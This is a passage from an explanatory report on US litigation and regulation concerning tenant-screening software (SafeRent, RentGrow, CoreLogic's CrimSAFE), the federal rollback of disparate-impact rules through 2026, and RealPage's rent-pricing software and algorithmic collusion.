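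### What the case left undecided

SafeRent denied any wrongdoing, and the court never found that it had discriminated. The order bars anyone from using the settlement as evidence of liability. The settlement ended the claims against SafeRent but not Louis's claims against Metropolitan. Other plaintiffs can cite Kelley's earlier ruling, but it does not bind other judges because it is a trial court's decision.

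SafeRent's fullest public explanation for settling appears in *Rental Applicants Reach $2.28M Settlement Agreement for Discriminatory AI-Powered Screening Tool* (Wharry, 2024). The company said it still believed that its scores complied with all applicable laws, but that defending the case would take time and money away from serving landlords. That is a plausible reason to settle, so the payment is weak evidence of guilt. SafeRent had told landlords that it chose and weighted the factors in its scores by how well they predicted a tenant's performance. A trial might have shown whether they did so for voucher holders. Before the mediation, SafeRent gave the plaintiffs' lawyers documents explaining its models, but only in confidence.

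### RentGrow and consumer protection law

A case in Washington, DC, takes a different legal route, through the city's consumer protection law. In October 2024 the National Association of Consumer Advocates, a nonprofit, sued RentGrow and its parent company, Yardi Systems, with help from the privacy group EPIC. RentGrow, one of the largest US screening companies, has screened people for the DC Housing Authority's public housing and voucher program since 2018, according to EPIC's *NACA v. RentGrow*.

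The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *NACA v. RentGrow, Inc. and Yardi Systems, Inc* alleges that RentGrow automatically assembles reports from public records, credit bureaus and data brokers without checking them for errors or bias, and misleads people about the reports' reliability. It also argues that a company that breaks the FCRA's accuracy rules commits an unfair practice under DC law. If the court accepts this argument, nonprofits could enforce the federal standard in other cases too, without waiting for a federal agency or a renter who knows about the error.

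RentGrow moved the case to federal court, which sent it back in May 2025. RentGrow then asked the local court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the association could not sue without identifying the consumers it represented. Judge Leslie Meek refused in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant RentGrow, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2025), issued on November 21. Meek held that it was enough for the association to represent the DC public in general, because the city's law lets a public interest organization sue on behalf of consumers. This makes it much easier for a nonprofit to bring a case there than under the FHA in the Second Circuit.

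RentGrow also said that it was not a "merchant" under the law because it sold its reports to landlords. Meek answered that the law covers companies that supply consumer services "directly or indirectly", which includes a vendor whose reports help decide who gets a home. Finally, RentGrow argued that the FCRA overrode the DC claim. It cited one provision that blocks certain lawsuits for negligence, defamation or invasion of privacy, and another that concerns deadlines in disputes over a consumer's file. Meek found that the association's claims involved neither issue. RentGrow filed its motion before the CFPB issued its October 2025 rule on state laws, so it may try a broader version of this argument later.

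The DC case avoids some of the difficulties Louis faced. To win on deception, the association needs to show that RentGrow misrepresented something important about its reports. It does not need to show a racial gap in refusals or prove that RentGrow controlled any landlord's decision. But a win on deception might only force the company to describe its product more honestly. The association also argues that biased screening is itself unfair, a harder claim that Meek's order did not analyze separately.

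Meek dismissed Yardi from the case because the court lacked jurisdiction over it. The claims against RentGrow could move on to discovery, and MLex's *In US tenant algorithm suits, progress in DC court* reported that the suit would advance in 2026. The association wants an order stopping RentGrow's screening service until the company corrects its errors and biases, but it must first prove they exist.

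## CrimSAFE and who answers for a rejected application

Unlike the SafeRent Score, the same company's CrimSAFE filter lets the landlord set the rule. In 2018 Carmen Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a nonprofit, sued the company, then named CoreLogic, over CrimSAFE's role in a rejected rental application. The Second Circuit ruled for CoreLogic on February 20, 2026.

### The refusal

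In July 2015 an accident left Arroyo's son Mikhail, a Latino man, with a brain injury. He could no longer walk, talk or care for himself. By April 2016 he was ready to leave his nursing home and live with his mother, who rented a one-bedroom apartment at ArtSpace, a building in Windham, Connecticut. She asked to move with him to a two-bedroom apartment there. WinnResidential, which managed ArtSpace and more than 120,000 apartments nationwide, first had to check his background.

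Judge Vanessa Bryant of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut described what happened next in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), which she decided after a ten-day trial. On April 26 the on-site manager entered Mikhail's details and received a report almost instantly. Based on his credit, it recommended accepting him with conditions. The criminal history section showed "Record(s) Found", with a request to verify that the records applied to him and to follow the landlord's own policies. The manager could not check the records because WinnResidential had hidden them from on-site staff. She told Arroyo that the company had refused her son and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note. The family never received the adverse action notice.

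The record was a pending Pennsylvania shoplifting charge from the year before the accident. Arroyo learned this only in December 2016, after the fair housing group took up her case. She sent the Pennsylvania court her son's medical history, and in April 2017 the court notified her that the charge had been withdrawn.

In February 2017 she had also filed a complaint against WinnResidential with Connecticut's civil rights agency, the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, asking for an exception because of Mikhail's disability. The commission held a hearing on June 13, and ten days later WinnResidential accepted him. He had waited almost fourteen months because of a charge that never led to a conviction. WinnResidential later agreed to pay $50,000 and train its staff in fair housing law.

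### How the landlord sets the filter

CrimSAFE searches more than half a billion criminal records from over 800 jurisdictions. CoreLogic sorts the offenses into 36 categories, largely following an FBI system. Before using the program, a landlord fills in a grid with a row for each category and four columns for the severity or outcome: felony convictions, other convictions, felony charges and other charges. In each of the 144 boxes, the landlord enters a lookback period, the number of years such a record counts. Convictions can count for up to 99 years and charges for up to seven, in line with the FCRA.

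WinnResidential had chosen to count pending theft charges for three years, according to CoreLogic's appeal brief (2024). Mikhail's charge was about two years old, so the program flagged it. If WinnResidential had entered one year instead of three, he would have passed.

On April 4, 2016, HUD warned landlords that an arrest without a conviction does not justify refusing someone. Three weeks after refusing Mikhail, WinnResidential changed the program's settings to ignore almost all pending charges, including theft. At trial the company admitted that it could have screened him again and approved him in May 2016.

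### Why the fair housing group could not sue

Because Mikhail is Latino, the Arroyos could challenge only CrimSAFE's effect on Latino applicants. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center also sued over CrimSAFE's effect on Black applicants. To bring that claim in federal court, the Center needed standing, which means a concrete injury of its own that the defendant caused and a court can remedy.

The group relied on *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), in which the Supreme Court let a housing nonprofit sue an apartment owner because false information the owner gave it had impaired its counseling and referral services. The Second Circuit later read the decision broadly and accepted that an organization had standing if it had to divert money to fight a practice.

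In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected that reading. Medical associations challenging federal rules on the abortion drug mifepristone had argued that their spending on studies, petitions and public education gave them standing. The Court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". The Second Circuit saw no difference between their position and the Connecticut group's. It treated the group's work investigating CoreLogic, helping renters and revising its trainings as the group's own choices about how to spend its money.

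The distinction is narrow, since the Connecticut group also helps individual renters. The court reasoned that the owner in *Havens* had directly disrupted a service the nonprofit already provided. An agency that places tenants in apartments, like the Somerville nonprofit that joined Louis's suit, might therefore have a stronger claim than one that mainly campaigns and educates.

The group tried to avoid this ruling. Law360's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. Corelogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* reported that the judges seemed skeptical of the plaintiffs' arguments in November 2024. Five months later the group asked to drop its claims. The court refused because the request came too late to save anyone work, and it noted that other courts deny such requests when a party may be trying to prevent a precedent. The claim about Black applicants ended without a ruling on whether CrimSAFE harmed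 them.

### The certificate without a seal

Arroyo had a court's authority to act for her son as his conservator, and she asked CoreLogic for his file the day after the refusal. Two months later she returned an incomplete form with a copy of her conservatorship certificate. The certificate stated that it was invalid without the court's impressed seal, and no seal was visible on the copy.

In September, CoreLogic's staff told Arroyo that they needed a power of attorney from Mikhail, who lacked the legal capacity to give one. The company dropped this demand only in mid-November, when it told her that a certificate with a visible seal would be enough. She faxed a copy the next day, but the seal again did not show, and she never sent a copy with a visible seal.

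Bryant ruled that CoreLogic had willfully violated the FCRA by setting an impossible condition, and awarded Mikhail $4,000. The Second Circuit reversed that ruling because the FCRA gives people a right to their files only if they provide proper identification. Arroyo had not done so even after receiving correct instructions, so she could not show that the wrong ones had kept her from the file. The court also rejected claims of disability discrimination, partly because CoreLogic had never received another request from a conservator.

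Once Arroyo knew about the charge, she cleared it in about four months. The Second Circuit accepted that earlier access to the file would have let her do so sooner, but this established only that Mikhail had standing to bring the claim.

### Proximate cause

Bryant first asked whether the FHA covered CoreLogic at all and concluded that it did not. The Second Circuit called this the wrong starting point and held, as Kelley had in Louis's case, that the Act excludes no class of defendant. A screening company can therefore violate the Act. But as part of the first step in a disparate-impact case, a plaintiff must prove that the company's conduct proximately caused the refusal.

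The test comes from *Bank of America Corp. v. City of Miami* (2017). Miami had accused banks of making predatory loans to Black and Hispanic residents, which it said led to foreclosures and cost the city tax revenue. The Supreme Court held that the harm must be directly related to the defendant's conduct, not merely foreseeable, and that liability generally stops at the first step in the chain of events.

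The Second Circuit listed five decisions that WinnResidential controlled:

| Landlord's decision | What WinnResidential did | What CoreLogic supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Which records count, and for how long | Counted pending theft charges for three years | The offense categories and maximum lookback periods |
| Which employees see the full record | Limited access to senior managers | Full access by default, with an option to restrict it |
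| What message appears on the report and in the notice | Used default wording on the report | Default messages and a sample notice |
| Whether to investigate further and send a notice | Refused Mikhail without checking the record; the notice never arrived | Training, and a tool for producing notices |
| Whether to accept the applicant | Refused him, then accepted him in June 2017 | Nothing |

The court reasoned that these decisions came between CoreLogic's product and the refusal, so the harm did not occur at the first step.

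Arroyo's lawyers argued that the Act covers a bad report if it makes housing harder to get. The court replied that many people's actions have that effect and the Act does not cover them all. The lawyers also argued that CoreLogic could have removed the option to screen out people who had been charged but not convicted. The court noted that the FCRA allows companies to report such charges for seven years. In its view, making a vendor responsible for limiting a landlord's choices would stretch the chain even further.

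The appeals court treated proximate cause as a question of fact, so it would overturn Bryant's finding only if the finding was clearly wrong. Another trial judge could therefore reach a different conclusion about another product, or about CrimSAFE if the evidence showed that landlords used it differently.

Neither court assessed the statistics that the plaintiffs said showed racial and ethnic disparities in every Connecticut rental market. The courts also did not consider the plaintiffs' proposed alternative of ignoring charges without convictions and any conviction more than nine years old, and attaching the underlying records to every unfavorable report.

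### The "cat's paw" argument

Arroyo also relied on employment law. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), supervisors who resented a hospital technician's military service made complaints about him that he said were false. A senior executive who did not share their bias reviewed his file and fired him. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable, because the executive's judgment did not automatically break the link between the supervisors' bias and the firing. Lawyers call this the cat's paw theory, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire.

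Arroyo compared CoreLogic to the supervisor and WinnResidential to the hospital executive. Her lawyers pointed out that the executive had at least reviewed a file, while WinnResidential's manager refused Mikhail without seeing his record.

The Second Circuit answered that the theory applies when one person manipulates another into acting as a "mere conduit" for discriminatory intent. CoreLogic had passed on accurate information selected by WinnResidential's criteria. This may be a narrow reading of *Staub*, in which the executive did exercise some judgment, but the court's point about the source of the rule is persuasive. CoreLogic had no biased policy to pass on. WinnResidential chose to count a pending theft charge, and the program applied that choice.

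### Did WinnResidential really decide?

The five decisions show what WinnResidential could have done, but its response to the state commission may be the best evidence of what it did. WinnResidential said that it did not know the facts behind the criminal findings. It hired a vendor to run the checks, trusted the results and said it therefore made its decisions "based on these results".

The Second Circuit mentioned this response in its account of the facts but not in its analysis of causation. There are reasons to discount it. A landlord facing a discrimination complaint has an incentive to blame its vendor. The regional manager who signed the response did not persuade Bryant at trial, and a more senior executive testified that some managers could see the full records. According to the Second Circuit, WinnResidential had told Arroyo about the shoplifting charge two months before she filed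 the complaint.

Still, the response fits how WinnResidential handled the application. The Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog's *No disparate impact liability against third-party criminal screening company servicing apartment building* (2026) describes a landlord that reviewed the background report before deciding, but the manager who turned Mikhail away saw only a flag.

In the National Housing Law Project's *Principal Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees* (2023), Arroyo's lawyers argued that CoreLogic sold landlords leasing decisions. It charged more for CrimSAFE than for CrimCHECK, a product that lists every matching record. In an August 2015 proposal, it promised WinnResidential that CrimSAFE would give its staff "an accept/decline leasing decision". The proposal also noted that WinnResidential hid the full reports from site managers, so CoreLogic knew that the people dealing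 with applicants could not check the records.

CoreLogic also decided which category each offense belonged in and which date to use for the record's age. In an earlier ruling, Bryant noted that one category combined vandalism with certain traffic accidents, so a landlord could not exclude vandals without also excluding people who had been in those accidents.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in November 2023 with HUD's lawyers, supported the plaintiffs on causation. It compared screening companies to home insurers. Courts have held that insurers can make housing unavailable, because a buyer without insurance cannot get a mortgage, even though the lender could waive the insurance requirement. The government argued that the landlord's control was relevant but should not settle the case. It wanted Bryant to examine how often ArtSpace departed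 from CrimSAFE's results, how other landlords used them and how CoreLogic marketed the product.

The comparison with insurers only partly works, because an insurer refuses customers under its own rules, while CrimSAFE applied WinnResidential's. But the government was right to ask how often landlords overruled the program. If they almost never did, their power to do so would be little evidence that they were making the decisions. The appeal briefs do not give a figure. CoreLogic wrote that landlords often accepted applicants whom CrimSAFE had flagged, but also that it generally could not see landlords' final decisions.

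CoreLogic's strongest argument was that CrimSAFE's filter helped applicants. Among the same applicants, CrimCHECK found criminal records for 14%, while CrimSAFE flagged 6%. An unfiltered search would have found Mikhail's charge too. CoreLogic had also emailed WinnResidential about HUD's new guidance eleven days before the refusal and urged its customers to have lawyers review their criteria. It could not make WinnResidential change its settings sooner or run a second check.

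But an unfiltered report would have shown a manager with access to it that the record was a shoplifting charge. Hiding the charge made it harder to see how trivial the reason for the refusal was. WinnResidential chose to hide it, so it bears most of the blame, though CoreLogic designed and sold the option.

### From a filter to a score

Mikhail's report combined a criminal-record filter with a credit score. The credit result could be "accept", "accept with conditions" or "decline". Bryant contrasted this with the milder criminal result, "Record(s) Found", and concluded that the criminal result was not a decision. By the same reasoning, the credit result looks much more like a decision.

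Louis's landlord could set a cutoff but not the formula, so it controlled less of the process than WinnResidential did. In principle, it could still have rejected the recommendation.

A scoring vendor could argue that this last choice is enough to protect it, because liability stops at the first step and a leasing agent must still refuse the applicant after seeing the score. But the Second Circuit also relied on the fact that CoreLogic did not create the screening policy. A scoring vendor does set the weights in its score, and a landlord cannot meaningfully choose a rule it cannot see. Kelley used similar reasoning in allowing the claims against SafeRent to proceed.

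The second argument is stronger, although the cat's paw theory would add little to it because the Second Circuit described the theory as a way of transmitting discriminatory intent, which a disparate-impact plaintiff does not have to prove.

The ruling may also reward vendors for offering choices that landlords rarely use. CoreLogic added an override button, opened the full record by default and told landlords' staff to follow their own policies, but WinnResidential's manager still treated the flag as final.

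CrimSAFE could also email adverse action notices automatically after a delay, during which the landlord could cancel them. WinnResidential used this feature for a time, though not at ArtSpace. When a landlord routinely lets the notices go out, its role shrinks to not canceling them. A vendor whose software leaves the landlord no decision could not use CoreLogic's main defense.

### Where the ruling applies

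The decision binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and later panels of the Second Circuit, unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes the rule. Federal judges elsewhere may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. Massachusetts is in a different circuit, so plaintiffs there can still rely on Kelley's ruling.

State courts can also read their own housing laws more broadly, and plaintiffs in Massachusetts can still use that state's ban on aiding discrimination to sue vendors.

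Landlords remain liable for their own screening rules under the FHA, even if they rely entirely on a vendor's report. The Arroyos' settlement with WinnResidential came from a complaint about disability, so it did not test whether the company's criminal-record settings discriminated against Latino or Black applicants. To find out, a renter would have to sue the landlord, and would probably still need the vendor's data to prove the case.

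## The withdrawal of federal disparate-impact rules

A renter who challenges a landlord's screening software will rarely find anyone who meant to discriminate. A vendor can build a score by using a program to find the weights that best predict which past tenants paid the rent. If credit history predicts payment, it gets a large weight, and groups with worse credit get lower scores. Nobody has to think about race, and SafeRent did not hold data on applicants' race. Even proof that a vendor learned of the gap in scores between groups and kept selling the score would not generally establish intent.

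A renter therefore has mostly outcomes to point to, and disparate impact is the legal theory under which those outcomes can count as evidence. Since April 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing its disparate-impact rules one by one.

| Step | Date | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a rejected renter's own lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14281 | April 23, 2025 | In force for federal agencies | None directly |
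| Justice Department rule on recipients of its funds | December 10, 2025 | Final | None, because private plaintiffs lost this claim in 2001 |
| HUD proposal to delete its FHA test | January 14, 2026 | Not final | The claim would survive without HUD's written test |
| CFPB rule on credit discrimination | July 21, 2026 | In effect, with two lawsuits against it | None for an ordinary lease |
| HUD proposal on recipients of its funds | August 10, 2026 | Not final | None, because private plaintiffs lost this claim in 2001 |

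### The executive order

In Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told all agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. HUD, the Justice Department, the CFPB and the FTC had 45 days to review their pending cases that relied on disparate-impact liability. All agencies had 90 days to review existing consent judgments and injunctions.

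An executive order directs the executive branch but cannot amend the FHA or dictate how judges interpret it. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of US civil rights groups, argued in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order pushes agencies to ask courts to lift consent decrees the agencies have already won. The order's wording is vaguer ("appropriate action"), and a judge would have to agree to each request. The SafeRent settlement is probably safe because private plaintiffs negotiated it.

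The more immediate loss is the government's help in lawsuits brought by others. In 2023 the Justice Department argued for a broad reading of the FHA in Mary Louis's case and supported the plaintiffs on causation in the CrimSAFE appeal. The department would be very unlikely to file either brief under this order.

Trump also told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability based on a federally protected trait, such as race or sex. Voucher use is not a protected trait under the FHA, so Louis's source-of-income claim under Massachusetts law looks less exposed to such a challenge than her state claim of race discrimination.

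Within months, HUD decided to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination and revoked guidance that it considered inconsistent with the FHA's text, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, written for the landlords it represents. In November 2025 HUD Secretary Scott Turner also wrote to housing authorities and owners, substantially changing how they should screen for criminal records. Such documents do not bind courts, but landlords act on them. For example, within weeks of HUD's 2016 warning about arrests, WinnResidential had CrimSAFE ignore almost all pending charges.

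### Agencies that receive federal money

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which include public housing and many state welfare programs. For decades federal regulations also barred recipients from using "criteria or methods of administration" that had a discriminatory effect, wording broad enough to cover a scoring program.

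In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private people could not sue to enforce those effects rules. Only the agencies could, so once an agency deletes its rule, nobody can bring a claim under it. The Justice Department deleted its rule for the bodies it funds, such as police departments, in December 2025. The Education Department deleted its rule for schools in July 2026, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

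In August 2026, HUD proposed to repeal its Title VI disparate-impact rules too. *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency's Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations* (Williams, 2026), a notice from the National Low Income Housing Coalition, gives October 9 as the comment deadline. Until the repeal is final, HUD could in theory use Title VI against a housing authority whose screening score rejected far more Black applicants than white ones. Afterward it could not, though the applicants could still sue under the FHA, which also covers public landlords. The order calls for the same repeal at every agency. If the remaining departments comply, people scored for food aid or home care will have no similar fallback, because the FHA covers only housing.

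HUD's legal argument is strongest on Title VI. The Supreme Court wrote in *Sandoval* that the statute itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and HUD argues that an agency cannot use a regulation to prohibit what the statute permits.

### HUD's test under the Fair Housing Act

The same argument does not work for the FHA, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Inclusive Communities* that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. HUD does not dispute this in its January 2026 proposal, as Lehman notes. The proposal would delete the three-step test and a sentence elsewhere in the regulations stating that a practice's effect can be enough to establish discrimination. HUD had not issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the test was still in force.

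HUD relies mainly on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. HUD reasons that its test no longer carries special weight, that courts have kept developing the law since HUD wrote the test, and that judges should settle what the Act means. HUD also said that the repeal would not override state law.

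A rejected renter could therefore still sue under the FHA, but judges would no longer have a common written test. The blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026) noted that repeal would arguably remove a uniform framework for the companies too. Before 2013, appeals courts disagreed about which side had to prove what, which can decide a case. In the invented example of the 650 cutoff, the tenants' lawyer had to prove that accepting a year of on-time rent would protect the landlord equally well. One court might keep that burden on the lawyer, while another might make the landlord prove that no such alternative existed. A vendor that sells the same score nationwide could have to defend it under several tests.

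HUD gave the public 30 days to comment instead of its usual 60, saying the change would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. In NFHA's *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), fair housing and other civil rights groups urged HUD to keep the regulation.

Renters would keep their right to sue, but they also depend on HUD to investigate, and HUD has already decided to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination. A renter who can't afford a lawyer can complain to HUD for free, and a complaint about a screening score is nearly always about its effects. If HUD sets such complaints aside, the renter has to find a lawyer, and probably a statistician, within the FHA's two-year limit for lawsuits, and the right to sue is much less useful to renters who can't pay for them.

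### The CFPB's credit rule

The CFPB's rule eliminates disparate-impact liability under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts for-profit lenders' special purpose credit programs, which are meant to reach groups that have had trouble borrowing.

The rule has little effect on tenant screening, even though landlords use credit scores, because an ordinary rental application generally does not count as "credit" under the Act. It does affect people seeking a mortgage or a loan for a deposit or rent.

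Mortgage borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the FHA, which covers home financing. A renter refused a deposit loan may not have that option, because the FHA's lending provisions mainly concern loans to buy, build or repair a home, or loans secured by one. That renter could argue that the credit statute forbids unjustified disparate effects, a question the Supreme Court has not decided. *Loper Bright* would help the renter, because judges no longer have to defer to the CFPB's reading of the statute, whether old or new.

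Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. Two fair housing and lending nonprofits and two private consultancies filed the first in Washington, DC, on May 27, 2026. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they argue that the CFPB abandoned 50 years of consistent practice without good reason, allowed only 32 days for comment and ignored the costs to consumers. They also claim the bureau's acting director held the post unlawfully. They did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to block the rule while the case continued, so it could take effect as planned.

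The National Urban League, a civil rights organization, and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) quotes one of their lawyers, Odette Williamson, as saying that credit discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways in the age of AI-enhanced financial products". Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing that day. If either court strikes down the rule, lenders would presumably face the old standard again.

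### Whether the rules presume guilt

The administration mainly objects that disparate impact treats a statistical gap as proof of wrongdoing. Trump's order describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. In January, HUD made a similar claim about its own regulation.

That is a poor description of the test. A plaintiff must identify a practice and prove that it caused the gap, and the defendant can win by justifying the practice. The Arroyos lost on causation before any court weighed their statistics. HUD's two claims are also hard to reconcile. If the regulation presumed guilt, deleting it would change people's legal obligations, but HUD shortened the comment period on the grounds that deletion would not.

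HUD made a better argument in August, that an organization may not know about a gap until it investigates, that investigating costs money, and that the organization may then feel pushed to adjust its decisions by race to avoid a lawsuit. This would be a problem for a small landlord that buys a score, because the landlord would have to justify the score in court while the vendor holds most of the evidence about whether it works. Justice Kennedy raised a similar worry about quotas in *Inclusive Communities*.

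Still, a landlord can measure results by race without using race to decide who gets in. In the invented example, the landlord has to count Black and white applicants to see the gap, but the fairer rule applies equally to both groups, and 25 more white applicants also get in. The incentive that HUD describes exists, but a landlord who acted on it by lowering the cutoff only for Black applicants would be committing disparate treatment, which the FHA already forbids.

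### Fewer federal cases

Private groups would have to do more of the work that HUD gives up, and they are losing funding too. NFHA reports that the administration tried several times to cut off funding for local fair housing nonprofits. Some closed temporarily and most reduced their services. Sixteen states and the District of Columbia sued HUD, accusing it of wrongfully trying to cut off money for enforcement against discrimination based on traits such as sexual orientation. They later agreed to drop the case, according to Law360's *States Drop Suit Over HUD's Fair Housing Funding Changes*.

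The effect of the cuts has also become harder to measure. HUD and the Justice Department refused to give NFHA their complaint data for its 2026 report, the first refusal since the series began in 1996. HUD also withheld the figures for the state and local agencies it funds. NFHA could collect the Justice Department's cases from a public website, but it had no other source for the rest of the data.

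More than 55% of the complaints that NFHA could count concerned disability, while those about race, color, national origin and religion fell. The drop is weak evidence that racial discrimination is declining, especially where software is involved, because a rejected applicant rarely learns how applicants of other races fared.

### What the states have done

On September 17, 2026, fourteen attorneys general responded with the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They said that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a law passed by Congress, and that civil rights laws still cover intentional discrimination and unjustified effects. They argued that examining effects can "smoke out well-disguised intentional discrimination". They encouraged companies and public bodies to collect data on their own practices, a kind of investigation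 that HUD considers a burden.

The fourteen include California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, but not Connecticut, where Carmen Arroyo brought her case. The guidance creates no new rights or duties, and states that did not sign it may have equally strong laws. Its practical value is as a warning to landlords and lenders in the fourteen states that they could still face an investigation even if the federal government does not pursue them.

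California also passed a law, Assemblymember Mia Bonta's AB 801, which became Chapter 871 of the state's 2026 statutes on September 30, according to CalMatters' *AB 801* (2026). The June version, as described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 801 (Bonta)* (2026), required the state's financial regulator to examine banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders at least every four years for compliance with discrimination laws. In a statement published by the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, Bonta presented it as a response to the loss of disparate-impact protections in credit, cuts to HUD's fair housing staff and the federal government's decision to drop redlining cases, which concern lenders that avoid neighborhoods because of race.

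Regular examinations suit automated decisions because an examiner can see the results for every applicant without waiting for one of them to suspect discrimination and sue. But Bonta's bill was about lenders and did not provide for similar checks on landlords or tenant screening companies. A California renter rejected because of a score would still have to bring a complaint without data on other applicants' results.

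## RealPage and the setting of rents by shared software

Besides screening applicants, software suggests rents in many large US apartment buildings. RealPage, a Texas company that the FTC had already pursued over its criminal-record matching, is the country's largest supplier of revenue management software for apartments. Its critics mainly accuse it of helping competing landlords price together, which would raise the rent for everyone in the building, rather than of treating some renters worse than others. Discrimination law and the FCRA barely cover that complaint, so tenants and prosecutors have turned to antitrust law.

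### How the software arrives at a rent

RealPage licenses three products: AI Revenue Management (AIRM), YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), filed to explain its settlement with the company, gives the fullest official description of them. Landlords keep records of their leases and payments in property management software, such as RealPage's OneSite. AIRM and YieldStar take data from those systems on applications, new leases, renewal offers, tenants' responses to those offers and expected occupancy.

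The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favors strong enforcement of competition law, points out that RealPage updates these data every night and that they include the rent tenants pay after discounts. Competitors can look up an advertised rent of $1,600, but they ordinarily cannot see that the landlord offered a free month to fill the apartment. RealPage and its customers also phoned and emailed other buildings to ask for such details, a practice called a market survey.

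LRO uses data that the landlord enters. A landlord could enter only rents from public listings, but the department noted that users had at times also entered competitors' confidential information.

AIRM uses three models. AI Demand predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment at a particular property. AI Supply I predicts whether a tenant whose lease is ending will renew, before the landlord has approved a renewal rent. AI Supply II makes the same prediction using the approved rent. Together they help AIRM estimate how many apartments will become vacant and how many people will want them.

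The program compares those forecasts with the number of leases the landlord wants to sign. It uses a curve that relates rent to demand to recommend a rent for each group of apartments with the same floor plan, and it also produces a price for each apartment. If a building has less than two years of its own leases, RealPage can fill the gap with records from another building, which it calls surrogate data.

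Competitors' nonpublic data could therefore affect a rent both when RealPage trained its models on the data and each time the program used the data to produce a price.

The program then applied rules that RealPage called guardrails, which could override the models. According to the government's complaint, AIRM and YieldStar used competitors' data to set a price floor and a price ceiling, and the recommended rent could rise above the ceiling but could not fall below the floor. For example, with a hypothetical floor of $1,450 and ceiling of $1,650, a calculated rent of $1,400 would become $1,450, while a calculated rent of $1,700 could stand. Another guardrail raised the recommended rent once a floor plan had reached its target occupancy.

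Property managers could turn on automatic acceptance instead of reviewing each recommendation. According to the American Antitrust Institute's summary of the complaint, RealPage made it slow and difficult to reject recommendations and encouraged landlords to use the automatic setting.

### Two landlords, alone and with pooled data

In a made-up example, Alder Court and Birch Court stand across the street from each other. Each has 100 identical apartments and can charge $1,500 or $1,600 a month. Each building's costs are the same at either rent.

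| Rents (invented figures) | Alder: apartments let | Alder: monthly income | Birch: apartments let | Birch: monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1,500 | 90 | $135,000 | 90 | $135,000 |
| Alder $1,600, Birch $1,500 | 83 | $132,800 | 94 | $141,000 |
| Both charge $1,600 | 87 | $139,200 | 87 | $139,200 |

If the owners set rents independently, both charge $1,500. Alder earns less if it raises its rent to $1,600 while Birch stays at $1,500. Even if Birch has already raised its rent, Alder earns $141,000 by staying at $1,500 and only $139,200 by matching the increase. Both would be better off at $1,600, but each has a reason to undercut the other. They can also do this secretly. If both advertise $1,600, Birch can offer a free month, which lowers its average rent over a year to about $1,467, and Alder finds out only when its own apartments stay empty.

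Now both owners license the same program and send it their leases every night. A free month at Birch shows up in the data the next day. The program recommends $1,600 to both, and each owner knows the other gets its advice from the same program. Each owner earns $4,200 more a month. The 174 households who rent there each pay $100 more a month, and six apartments that someone would have rented stand empty. The owners have never spoken to each other. Economists call this hub-and-spoke collusion, with the software company as the hub and the landlords as the spokes. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) uses RealPage as its example.

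Pooled data can also lower a rent. Suppose Birch advertises $1,600 but signs its leases at $1,500. Alder, going by the advertisement, would ask for $1,600, but it could learn that the going rate is $1,500 from a program that uses Birch's signed leases. The effect on rents depends on whether the program calculates the best rent for one building or the best rent for both if both follow its recommendations. An owner cannot tell from the recommendation which rent it is, so researchers have to infer this from the rents that landlords later charged.

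### The evidence on rents

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, brought the software to wide attention in October 2022 with an investigation based on interviews and RealPage's promotional material. It reported that legal experts thought the company's methods could lead to cartel-like behavior. It also found that ten property managers ran 70% of the apartments in one Seattle neighborhood, and that all ten used RealPage's pricing software. That shows how landlords could coordinate, but not whether rents there were higher as a result.

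Prosecutors later cited a landlord who told RealPage that it had started raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within eleven months. The example has no comparison group, so some of that increase might have happened without the software. A landlord who buys pricing software may already have been planning to charge more.

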